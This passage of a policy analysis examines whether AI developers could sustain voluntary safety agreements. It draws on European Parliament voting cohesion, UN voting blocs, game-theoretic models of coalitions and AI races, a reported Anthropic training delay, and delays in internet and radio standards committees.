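A study by Edoardo Bressanelli and colleagues, which Papakostas and colleagues also summarise, bears more directly on why groups vote together. It covers 1999 to 2011 and compares ordinary bills with "early agreements", which a few negotiators from the Parliament and the Council settle informally at the start of the process. The big centrist groups, which often took part in the negotiations, voted more cohesively on the early agreements. But these agreements also made it harder for outsiders to see how the Parliament had reached its decision.

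The present Parliament shows a similar pattern. Papakostas and colleagues analysed 221 roll calls from its first year, up to July 2025, and measured how far each national party's voting was from its group's on a scale from 0 to 10. The middle half of the parties' scores spans a smaller range in a more cohesive group. That range was about 0.7 in the EPP, the Socialists and the liberal Renew group, which together usually form the governing majority. It was above 1.1 in two groups to their right, the European Conservatives and Reformists and the Patriots for Europe.

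Neither the number of parties in a group nor its number of seats explains the difference in cohesion. The EPP has 47 parties and Renew has 35, yet both are much more cohesive than the Patriots, who have 16. Renew also has fewer seats than the Patriots, 75 against 85. *Cohesion and Coalition Formation in the European Parliament*, an analysis of the Parliament elected in 2014, found that the Greens, a small group, were the most cohesive, closely followed by the Socialists and the EPP.

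The size of a group's member delegations may affect defection more than the size of the group itself. Faas found that large national delegations were less likely to defect than small ones, perhaps because a group works harder to find a compromise when a large delegation threatens to defect.

The governing groups may be more united because they have power, or because they already agreed more. They also help write the compromises they vote on, so they have often settled their differences before the vote. The 2025 figures cannot separate these explanations. The way the figures count absences can also make a party whose only member is often absent look rebellious.

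Even so, the smallest group, Europe of Sovereign Nations, shows that posts and money are not enough to create unity. It has 27 members from eight parties and formed around the Alternative for Germany. Papakostas and colleagues describe it as an artificial construction that exists to secure the funding, speaking time and committee places that come with group status. Its parties vote together against environmental rules, where they already agree, but split over energy, foreign policy and Russia.

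Other groups also split on particular subjects. The environment is the most divisive subject for both the EPP and Renew. The Left is reasonably united overall but deeply divided over Russia.

A group can also become more cohesive by losing its dissenters. In Faas's data, the British Conservatives defected from the EPP's group more often than any other delegation. Hix attributed their dissent to their distance from the group on both left–right questions and European integration. In 2009 they left and helped to found the European Conservatives and Reformists. The EPP then looked more united, although the members who stayed had not necessarily changed how they voted. A safety body would look more united in the same way if its most reluctant developer left.

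### A body without whips

Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The blocs that states form have no whips to tell members how to vote and track whether they do, and they do not choose who represents each government. If a bloc's members still vote together, they must either already agree or have their own reasons to coordinate.

*Profit shifting from Nigeria to Europe* describes two votes on whether the UN should lead negotiations on international tax rules. Many European governments preferred the plan of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In November 2023 the UN resolution passed by 125 votes to 48, with 9 abstentions. Every African state that voted supported it. All 27 members of the European Union opposed it, casting more than half of the votes against. Norway, which is outside the Union, abstained.

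The next vote, in August 2024, was on the terms for negotiating a tax convention. This time all the EU members abstained. Eight OECD countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, voted against.

The EU states probably coordinated their votes, because all 27 moved together from opposition to abstention. Each could have opposed the first resolution simply because it disliked the text, but all 27 were unlikely to switch to abstention independently. They could coordinate without whips because they bargain with one another over so much else. The wider circle of rich countries has fewer such ties, and in 2024 it divided between abstention and opposition.

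These two votes show that a UN bloc can stay united without control over its members' careers, at least when the members have similar interests and expect to need one another again. Two votes on one subject are too little evidence to tell how often UN blocs split.

### The conditions for a split, applied to AI developers

The table lists the conditions under which voting blocs tend to split, with a judgement on the strength of the evidence for each. The last column gives examples of what each condition might look like in a safety body, but nobody has tested these parallels.

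| A bloc is more likely to split when | Evidence | Possible parallel among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who controls a member's future opposes the bloc's position | Strong; several studies using different methods | A major investor or the home government opposes a standard |
| The members are far apart on an issue that matters to the outsider | Strong; opening positions and votes, in different decades | A test would hold back a developer's most important product |
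| The outsider will soon pass judgement on the member | Fairly strong, though only for elections | A funding round or a big launch is close |
| The outsider is losing the argument elsewhere | Moderate; one study of 39 controversies | A government isolated in international talks leans on its own developers |
| The decision distributes money | Moderate | A standard costs some members far more than others |
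| Dissent could change the result | Moderate | One objection can stop a proposal |
| The bloc has little to give or withhold | Moderate; mostly a trend over five terms | The body controls no posts, contracts or licences |

An important difference between a developer and a member of the European Parliament is that a national party takes positions on particular votes and can tell its members what to do, while investors seldom have a view on which virology test a safety body should adopt. Investors care about revenue and release dates, and the company's managers work out what that implies for the standard. An investor who never mentions the standard may still be the reason a developer opposes it, much as a national party can control its members without moving anyone down its candidate list.

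The model fits better when applied to the individual representatives. Those who vote in the Frontier Model Forum are senior employees of member firms. A firm can replace its representative at any time, whereas a national party usually has to wait for the next election, so in Hix's terms N is close to 1. The Forum has no power over representatives' careers, so E is close to 0. We should therefore expect representatives to vote as their companies want practically every time. If the Forum is united, it is probably because the companies agree or have struck a bargain, not because the Forum has disciplined anyone.

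The Forum may struggle to raise E for the companies themselves. It has few posts to hand out, and serving on its working groups is a burden as well as a privilege. Its most valuable benefit may be the exchange of information about jailbreaks and security flaws. But if it cut off a member that rejected a standard, the others would lose that member's warnings, and attackers might find it easier to misuse that member's models. A party group loses much less when it takes a committee chair away from a rebel, because it can give the post to someone else.

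Safety bodies also make few decisions. The European Parliament held 1,031 roll calls in the year that Hix studied. A delegation that gives way on farm subsidies can ask for help with fishing quotas later that week, which may partly explain why so many early disagreements had disappeared by the vote. Members of a body that adopts two standards a year have far fewer chances to return a concession, so a member that loses on one standard may reasonably treat the loss as final.

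Having few members can make dissent both more and less likely. In the Parliament, a delegation of five may keep quiet because its dissent would change nothing. That reason does not apply in a body of six that works by consensus. But the others must take each member's objections as seriously as those of a large delegation in the Parliament, so they will probably offer concessions to win that member's agreement.

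Government pressure may not divide the Forum. Its six members are American companies, so a demand from Washington would reach all of them at once, and could even unite them if it affected their products in similar ways. In a body that included developers from the United States, China and Europe, each home government could press its own companies to take a different position. The experience of the European Parliament would be much more relevant to such a body, which would be most at risk of splitting on the few issues that governments consider vital.

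## Which agreements hold without an enforcer

A safety body that cannot hand out posts or withdraw licences has to rely on rules its members would keep anyway. An agreement is self-enforcing if, without an outside enforcer, each member prefers to keep it given what the others will do. Economists have studied when such agreements can exist, first for cartels, then for environmental treaties and recently for AI developers. Their models are far simpler than the AI industry, but they help show which facts about it matter.

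### Stable coalitions

A cartel keeps prices high by producing less. A firm outside the cartel sells at the same high price and can produce as much as it likes, so every member has some reason to leave. A cartel has internal stability if no member would gain by leaving, and external stability if no outsider would gain by joining.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no country can be forced to sign. A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. AI developers are in a similar position if a disaster at one would hurt the others, for instance by turning customers against AI in general.

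Suppose there are six developers. When one takes a precaution, it gives up 2.5, and every developer, itself included, gains 1. A developer that acts alone has a net loss of 1.5, so none acts. If all six act, each gets 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. Now suppose some of them form a coalition whose members take the precaution only if doing so leaves them better off as a group.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
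|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they do not act) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – | 5 |

A coalition of three is stable. If one member leaves, the other two would lose 0.5 each by carrying on, so they stop and everyone gets 0. No outsider wants to join, because joining would reduce its payoff from 3 to 1.5. A coalition of four is not stable, since a member that leaves gets 3 instead of 1.5 while the remaining three carry on without it. Coalitions of five and six are unstable for the same reason.

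The stable outcome is worth 10.5 in total, of which the three outsiders get 9. Full cooperation would be worth 21.

The size of the stable coalition in this game depends on the cost of the precaution, and the coalition is larger when cooperation has less to offer. At a cost of 4.5, a coalition of five is stable and produces a total gain of 7.5, out of the 9 that full cooperation would bring. At a cost of 1.5, full cooperation would bring 27, but only two developers stay in and the total gain is 9.

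Adding developers reduces the share of the possible gain that a stable coalition achieves. With 60 developers and the original cost of 2.5, the stable coalition still has three members and achieves only 5% of what full cooperation would. This fits Barrett's result, from two different models, that self-enforcing treaties do little good when many countries share the resource. Frontier AI has few developers, which helps, but in this example six are enough to lose half of the possible gain.

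Stability also doesn't guarantee that a coalition will form. Every developer would rather be one of the three outsiders than one of the three members, so each may wait for others to go first. Suppose they all decide at once, without consulting each other, and each joins with the same probability. The probability at which no developer could do better by choosing differently is about 22%, and at that rate three or more join only about 13% of the time.

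### Minimum-participation clauses

A larger group can hold together if every member is indispensable. Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect only when a set number of parties have joined. If the minimum is six and five others join, a developer gets 3.5 by joining and 0 by refusing, because without a sixth member nobody takes the precaution.

The clause deters holdouts only if the other members would abandon the agreement when one refuses. If five have signed and the sixth refuses, the five get 2.5 each by waiving the clause and going ahead, or 0 by respecting it. A member that expects them to go ahead will refuse and get 5. In this example, only a threshold of three needs no further commitment, because two members would be better off stopping than going ahead without a third. A higher threshold is credible only if the signatories can prevent themselves from rewriting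 the clause later.

The clause also doesn't deal with a developer that signs and then skips the tests. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Barrett considers trade restrictions for this purpose, but warns that restrictions strong enough to work may not be credible. The same doubt applies to a threat to abandon an AI safety agreement, because carrying out the threat would hurt those who made it.

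### Repeated dealings

Developers deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them another way to sustain an agreement. Suppose all six take the precaution in every round, but all stop for good if they detect a cheat. A cheat gets 5 in the first round, because it benefits from its five rivals' precautions without taking its own, and 0 in every round after that. A developer that cooperates gets 3.5 in every round.

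The comparison depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. It is below 1 because firms are impatient and because there may not be a next round. Cooperating for ever is worth 3.5/(1 − δ), so it beats cheating if

3.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.3

Most firms would meet that condition easily. But now suppose the others take four rounds to find out. The cheat collects 5 four times, which is worth 5(1 − δ⁴)/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

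δ⁴ ≥ 0.3, or δ ≥ 0.74

In either case, the agreement holds only if firms value a payoff received when punishment begins at 30% or more of the same payoff today. An agreement that all six firms like can therefore fail if detection is slow or if firms believe the contest will soon be over. A developer that sees only a 25% chance that the rivalry will last until its defection is detected has no reason to comply, however patient it is.

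*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) argues that when there are only a few developers, they are nearly certain to deal with each other again, which raises the discount factor. This is plausible if the current firms keep competing for years, but less so if one of them expects to pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the others.

Another weakness is that the punishment hurts everyone. After a collapse, each of the five innocent developers gets 0 a round, but they could get 2.5 each by continuing without the cheater or 3.5 each by forgiving it. They therefore have a strong reason to renegotiate, and a firm that foresees this will not fear the collapse. Barrett's second model accounts for this problem. It is a repeated game in which threats must be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the countries would not agree to drop them when the time came.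 In this model too, treaties achieve little when many countries are involved.

### A race with a shared disaster

These games treat precaution as a yes-or-no choice and leave out the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance.

The state of the game consists of the two firms' capabilities, A₁ and A₂, and a safety threshold, X, which stands for the progress of alignment research or society's preparedness. Each firm can raise its own capability at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). X rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do, so the capability of a firm that keeps racing will eventually exceed X.

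The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities, and D is its distance above the safety threshold. A disaster can happen only when D is positive, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the likelihood of a disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as D grows. A pause does not remove the hazard at once, because the existing models remain dangerous until the safety threshold rises to the frontier.

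Until a disaster, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

and firm 2 earns the same with the subscripts exchanged. A firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples α is 2 and β is 1, so a capability gain of 0.1 raises a firm's own profit by 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. Development itself costs nothing, and the firms ignore any harm to the public.

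Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under "racing", both firms always go at full speed. Under "pacing", firms with equal capabilities act as follows.

| Position of the frontier | What tied firms do |
|---|---|
| Below the safety threshold | Race |
| On the threshold | Advance at speed g, together with safety |
| Above it, up to a cutoff | Pause until safety catches up |
| Above the cutoff | Race |

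The cutoff is how far safety can lag before tied firms value racing as much as waiting. If safety is only a little behind, a short pause gives lasting protection. If it is far behind, the firms would have to give up growth for a long time while the danger continued, so they prefer to race and take profits while they can. An outsider would most want them to pause in this second case.

When one firm leads, the other races until it catches up. The leader can slow down, which makes it safer but loses its lead, or it can keep racing, either for a while or for ever. With β at 1, a firm with a lead of 0.1 earns about 10% more profit than it would in a tie at the same frontier. A leader close to the safety threshold may give up that extra profit to be safer, whereas one far above the threshold races for ever.

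Fudenberg and Koh reduce the risk to a single "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual risks. They use it to determine when each pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

| Effective hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
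| Between the two limits | Both |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In the example, g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For tied firms on the safety threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.34, relative to their current profit rate. Both would be about 16% better off if both paced, but if each expects the other to race, both race. Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to D, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

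Threats work better here than in the six-firm game. If the hazard never exceeds the upper limit and each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing, firms can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure. They need no more patience than that preference requires, because each firm sees the other's speed at once and can respond before a cheat gains anything.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress for a fixed time before deployment. A firm that races in secret for a time L gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. Pacing survives any delay when the effective hazard is high, but fails even with a short delay when it is low. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the delay is below a limit. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, that limit is about 0.61 units of time by their formula, roughly how long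 two racing firms would take to raise their profits by 84%. Firms can shorten the delay by revealing their internal progress, so Fudenberg and Koh see a role for outside evaluators working inside developers.

They also find that, if the hazard is constant and profits grow fast enough, two firms can both do better by taking turns to develop at risk than by pacing. An agreement can therefore be self-enforcing and good for its members while exposing everyone else to more danger than a simpler agreement would.

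### When the danger drops out

Other models of AI races reach gloomier conclusions, or more hopeful ones, because they make different assumptions about what one party's restraint achieves. Kapelko sets out a model that Tan published in 2025, in which two firms race to deploy a technology worth V. The deployment is safe with probability π, and a disaster costs each firm D, which in this model is an amount of damage. The leader pays a fixed cost I and takes most of the value, while the follower gets a share S:

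Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both firms bear the same expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a firm compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

With I = 1, S = 0.2, π = 0.8 and D = 10, firms race to be first once V passes 2.1, but the leader profits only if V is above 4.7. Tan calls the range between these two values the Suicide Region. At V = 3, the leader expects to lose 1.08 and the follower 1.52, so each firm would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If D rises to 100, the upper value rises to about 33 while the lower one stays at 2.1, so a greater danger widens the region without making firms less willing to race.

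In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger can make firms slow down, because a leader that slows down keeps the frontier lower and so reduces its own risk. In Tan's model, if a firm holds back, its rival deploys instead and the risk is the same. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption suits developers that release many models and can change speed between them, while Tan's suits a contest in which the first firm to deploy one decisive system takes nearly everything.

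Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on tamper-resistant AI chips, look at two rival states that have already made an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. A state that secretly breaks it starts a race, which ends in catastrophe for both with probability P. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement wins with probability W, and winning is worth U. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. The agreement holds if

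U × (1 − P) × W < 1

If U is 1.5 and P is 10%, neither state will cheat unless it has at least a 74% chance of winning. If U is 2, the figure falls to 56%. Quick detection helps by keeping W close to one half. When P is above 1 − 1/U, which is a third for U = 1.5, even certain victory does not make cheating worthwhile. (The report gives this limit as 1/U, which does not follow from its own condition.)

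This picture is more hopeful than Tan's because the states begin with an agreement that prevents the catastrophe, and each can preserve it by doing nothing. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth more than 0, racing is more attractive and the agreement less stable than the formula implies.

### One developer slows down

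At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, no particular incident prompted it, and Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied by January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

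In the six-firm game, a firm that takes a precaution alone loses 1.5, and each of the other five gains 1. The size of this benefit is uncertain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that delaying the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is small because research and development continue during the delay, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

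Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the company kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require of all frontier developers, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These delays are medians of wide ranges from one group's model.

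Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests another limit on what one developer can do. The danger depends on the frontier, so a leader that slows down reduces the danger only until a rival overtakes it and sets the frontier instead. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, but a much longer delay by one company might do little more for safety.

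The delay could achieve more if rivals copied it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that rivals often copy good practice because job candidates and customers reward it, and that a leading company has the most influence. This resembles the pacing equilibrium, where a leader benefits from restraint because its rival also holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader with a small head start over a rival that always races gets 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing. Slowing loses the leader 1.5%, so even a modest chance that the rival would slow down too could justify the attempt.

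So far the response has been more visible in public statements than in development schedules. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails. But a developer gives up less by supporting rules for everyone than by delaying its own next model. In Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the only step Anthropic took alone was to admit embedded evaluators. The essay left common standards and limits on speed to coordination among companies, partly because some forms of that coordination would need government support to be legal.

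A rival can respond to restraint only if the restraint is visible. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one. It adds that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The disclosure is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but it does not let a competitor check when training starts.

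The share price also doesn't show what the delay cost. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares by that day's close, and investors already knew of a delay from the prospectus.

### Unequal firms

The firms in the six-firm game are identical, but real developers differ, and inequality can make cooperation easier. Suppose one developer has so much to lose from a disaster that it gains 3 from every precaution anyone takes, while the others still gain 1. It will take the precaution even if nobody else does, since the precaution costs only 2.5. It can also pay the others to take it. Each of them loses a net 1.5 by taking the precaution, while the large developer gains 3, so a payment of 2 leaves both better off. With such payments all six cooperate, provided the large developer can check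 that the others take the precautions it pays for.

Agreement is harder when the race is unequal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may refuse to slow down because it would lose its advantage, and in Aarne and Petrie's, a state that is well ahead may not want an agreement. With U at 1.5, a state that has an 80% chance of winning will join only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. For AI developers, a concession might be a standard that suits the leader's models, but this would create the unequal burdens that make the others reluctant.

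### Unknown payoffs

Nobody knows the numbers that go into these models, and small errors can matter. In the stable coalition of three, each member gets 0.5. If one member believes that each precaution is worth 0.8 instead of 1, it expects to get 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1 and leaves. The other two then stop, so the agreement fails even if the member who left was wrong.

Developers may well disagree by more than that. Aarne and Petrie base their 10% chance of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey did not ask about an uncontrolled race, so Aarne and Petrie had to adjust for that. Even people who want AI development to slow down disagree about how much slowing would be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland believes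 this would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

So we cannot use the models to predict whether OpenAI and Google would keep to a particular standard. They are more useful for comparing conditions. In all of them, other things being equal, detecting defection faster or making departure worse for the member that leaves should help an agreement hold.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

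In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's best reply is to match the other, whether the other is pacing or racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help and will settle for a hare if they doubt one another. Aarne and Petrie's agreement is also a stag hunt when it is stable. Many discussions of AI instead assume that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, which calls for a penalty. In a stag hunt, each firm mainly needs good reason to believe that the other will hold back, so a credible promise or a visible first step may be enough.

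When the effective hazard is low, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma. The people who would prefer them to slow down are outside the game. A voluntary agreement will not help in this case, because the firms have nothing to gain from it. Only outsiders could change the firms' incentives, for example by making them pay for harm to the public.

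The prisoner's dilemma returns when firms can hide their progress for too long. Both may then prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing, but each can gain by racing in secret. In the example, this happens once firms can hide progress for more than 0.61 units of time. Two developers with the same fears and profits could therefore be in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending only on how quickly each can see what the other is building.

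## Agreeing on a technical standard: consensus, delay and deadlock

In the previous section's models, developers already know which precaution they are promising to take. Usually they have to choose it first, and firms in other industries have made similar choices for decades. Voluntary standards bodies write the rules that let phones, routers and web browsers from rival companies work together. Firms join freely and nobody has to use the standards, so these bodies offer good evidence of how long rivals take to agree on a technical standard and what happens when they can't.

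### What counts as agreement

Most standards bodies decide by consensus. Under the American National Standards Institute's (ANSI) 2006 definition, quoted in *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), consensus means that "substantial agreement has been reached by directly and materially affected interests". This requires more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and the body must consider every objection and try to resolve it.

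A body also needs a way to tell when it has reached consensus. In the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the Internet, each committee's chair decides whether there is "rough consensus", which usually means support from well over 51% of active participants. Other bodies count votes. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) describes the rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and of OASIS, a software consortium. The table applies these rules, and the 75% rule used by committees of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), to a body of six members who all vote yes or no.

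| Rule | Votes needed | Members that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds in favour (ISO) | 4 | 3 |
| Two-thirds in favour and no more than 25% against (OASIS) | 5 | 2 |
| 75% in favour (IEEE) | 5 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 6 | 1 |

Who holds the votes also matters. IEEE committees normally give one vote to each qualified individual, so a company that sends ten engineers has ten votes. ANSI tries to prevent one side from dominating by requiring that no single category of interest, such as producers or consumers, form a majority. The Frontier Model Forum would not meet that condition, because all six of its members are developers.

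### When delay becomes excessive

Simcoe models a committee of k + 1 members, each of which has its own proposal. In every period the members pay a cost to take part, and each tries to improve its proposal. The member with the best one, of quality q, then offers it to the others along with a concession that costs b for each of them. If all of them accept, the payoffs are

Winner: π(q, 1; ω) − kb

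Each other member: π(q, 0; ω) + γb

If anyone refuses, the committee meets again. The function π is what a member gets from the standard itself. It rises with q for everyone, and the 1 or 0 shows whether the member's own proposal won. The private gain from winning is ω, which might come from licence fees, a head start over rivals or not having to redesign a product. The efficacy of concessions is γ, the share (between 0 and 1) of the value given up in a concession that reaches the member receiving it.

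Suppose one of two firms proposes a standard. Adopting it is worth 8 to each firm, plus a private gain of 4 to the sponsor, so the sponsor would get 12 and its rival 8. If they keep negotiating, each expects a payoff worth 9 today, because the proposals may improve and either firm's may be chosen next time. The firms ought to adopt the proposal now, since that is worth 20 to them together and waiting is worth 18. But the rival will refuse, because it would get 8 now and expects 9 from waiting.

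If γ is 1, the sponsor can solve this by conceding 1, which leaves it with 11 and the rival with 9. If γ is 0.25, the sponsor has to concede 4 to make the rival better off by 1. That would leave the sponsor with 8, less than it expects from waiting, so the talks continue. If ω were 0, any proposal would give both firms the same payoff, and they would agree on when to stop.

Some delay is useful in this model because it gives engineers time to find a better design. Delay becomes excessive only when ω is above 0 and γ is below 1. Members then hold out for their own proposals, and compensating opponents for agreeing costs too much.

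The incentive to hold out also depends on the chance of winning, which is 1/(k + 1) for each of k + 1 identical members. In a very large committee, hardly anyone expects to win, so the delay approaches its efficient length. A body of six benefits much less from this effect.

For AI developers, ω would include the advantage a developer gets from a test on which its own models already do well. γ would depend on what developers could offer one another in place of that advantage. Simcoe notes that standards bodies tend to discourage cash payments, partly because they fear antitrust suits, so members mostly have to bargain with technical compromises and promises about patents.

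### The Internet Engineering Task Force, 1993 to 2003

In *Delay and de jure standardization*, Simcoe (2006) tested these ideas on the IETF during the years when the Internet became a business. Simcoe reports that 21 people attended the IETF's first meeting in 1986, and that by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000. The share of participants from private firms rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. Microsoft and AOL, which were then fighting over instant messaging, both sent proposals to the committee working on it.

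Standards also took longer over these years, but this could have had other causes, such as harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore compared standards with other IETF documents, which describe ideas or give advice without endorsing them. These go through the same review, often in the same committees, but a firm has little reason to block one because nobody has to comply with it. If commercial participation slows standards more than it slows these other documents, the likely reason is that firms are fighting over whose technology becomes the standard.

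The data cover 2,601 drafts. Standards took an average of 774 days from the first draft to the last revision, compared with 595 days for documents on the other track. Simcoe measured commercial participation by the share of company addresses on each committee's mailing list and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point in this ratio added 7.8 days to the gap between standards and the other documents. The ratio rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies 234 extra days, or about eight months.

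The eight-month estimate is based on the difference between two slopes. In the main analysis, each point of commercial participation added about 4.5 days for standards and subtracted 3.3 days for the other documents. The estimate therefore assumes that, without the disputes, standards would also have got faster as commercial participation rose. For standards alone, Simcoe's estimate is 4.2 days per point, or about four months in total. Comparing documents within the same committee gives 5.4 days per point. A method that allows for authors moving controversial standards to the other track gives 12.3 days, with a wide margin of error. Every method finds a delay, but its size is uncertain.

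The time to publication grew by 49 days a year for standards and by 31 days a year for the other documents, so most of the slowdown came from something other than conflict that delayed both, perhaps a growing workload.

Drafts with academic or non-profit authors took a further three to six months. Simcoe argues that these authors have little to trade. A large company can license a patent or support a rival's proposal in another committee, whereas a university usually cares about only one or two standards. The evidence for this delay is weaker, since it is not statistically significant when Simcoe compares documents within the same committee. If the explanation is right, a non-profit evaluator with an excellent test might still struggle to get it approved by a body of developers.

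The Frontier Model Forum's briefs resemble the IETF's advisory documents, so their regular publication is weak evidence that the members could agree on a binding test. The IETF separates requirements from advice by giving words such as "must", "should" and "may" fixed meanings in its standards, and a safety body could do the same.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

Members can make concessions in Simcoe's model, but in 1988 Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modeled standards committees as a war of attrition, in which neither side can compromise and each holds out until the other gives in. According to Farrell and Simcoe's summary, a committee in the 1988 model is more likely than the market to settle on one standard but is slow on average. When the two sides are evenly matched, tossing a coin at the start would be better.

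Farrell and Simcoe add a reason to wait. In their model each sponsor knows how good its own proposal is but not how good its rival's is. The sponsor of a poor proposal has less to gain from winning, so it gives in sooner and the better proposal wins. The price is delay, which depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the winner gets W times the quality of the adopted standard and the loser gets L times, vested interest is

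v = (W − L)/L

Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Their general formula then implies that a sponsor whose proposal has quality q will give in at time

t = −(v/r) × ln(1 − q²)

where r is the rate at which the firms discount the future. With v equal to 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year, a sponsor with a proposal of quality 0.5 holds out for 2.9 years and one with a proposal of quality 0.9 for 16.6 years. The longest deadlocks therefore occur when both proposals are good, which is when the choice between them matters least.

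As a remedy, they propose a neutral member who cannot judge the proposals but can end the contest by picking one at random. The table gives the expected quality of the adopted standard in the same example, discounted for delay.

| | Winner gets twice as much as loser | Winner gets four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until one side gives in | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Toss a coin at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
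| Neutral member picks at the best moment | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Adopt the better proposal at once (impossible, since nobody knows which it is) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At a discount rate of 10%, the neutral member should step in after about 14 months in the first case and seven in the second. By then the sponsors of weak proposals have given in. If both sides are still holding out, both proposals are probably decent, so picking the worse one does little harm.

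A committee would find it hard to openly settle disputes by coin toss. Farrell and Simcoe suggest giving neutral participants a deciding vote instead, which keeps a weaker form of consensus. In an AI safety body, a government testing office or an independent evaluator could cast this vote if it did not depend on any developer for money.

The model assumes, optimistically, that only the quality of a proposal makes its sponsor willing to wait. Farrell and Simcoe point out that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a long contest may favour the large firm's proposal over the best one. In a safety body, the developer best able to wait may be the one that would most prefer to have no standard, in which case delay would tend to select the weakest test.

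### The ultra-wideband deadlock

The clearest example of such a war comes from the IEEE committee 802.15.3a. In December 2002 the IEEE approved the committee's project to write a standard for ultra-wideband, a radio technology for sending large amounts of data across a room. By July 2003 two proposals were left. Intel and many consumer electronics companies supported one, and Motorola led the supporters of the other.

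The committee's rules set two steps for choosing a standard (Malakooty, 2006, *Ultra Wideband Technology and the Struggle to Adopt a Standard*). A simple majority chose between the proposals, and the winner then needed 75% in a confirmation vote. If it failed twice, the contest started again. In July 2004, Motorola's side won the first step by 74 votes to 73. In March 2005, its proposal failed a second confirmation vote, with 86 votes in favor and 66 against, or 56.6% (Wineinger, 2005, *Atlanta Meeting Minutes*). Two months later, Intel's side won the first step by 45 to 41, but its proposal also failed confirmation, with 44 votes in favor and 36 against (McInnis, 2005, *Cairns, Australia Meeting Minutes*).

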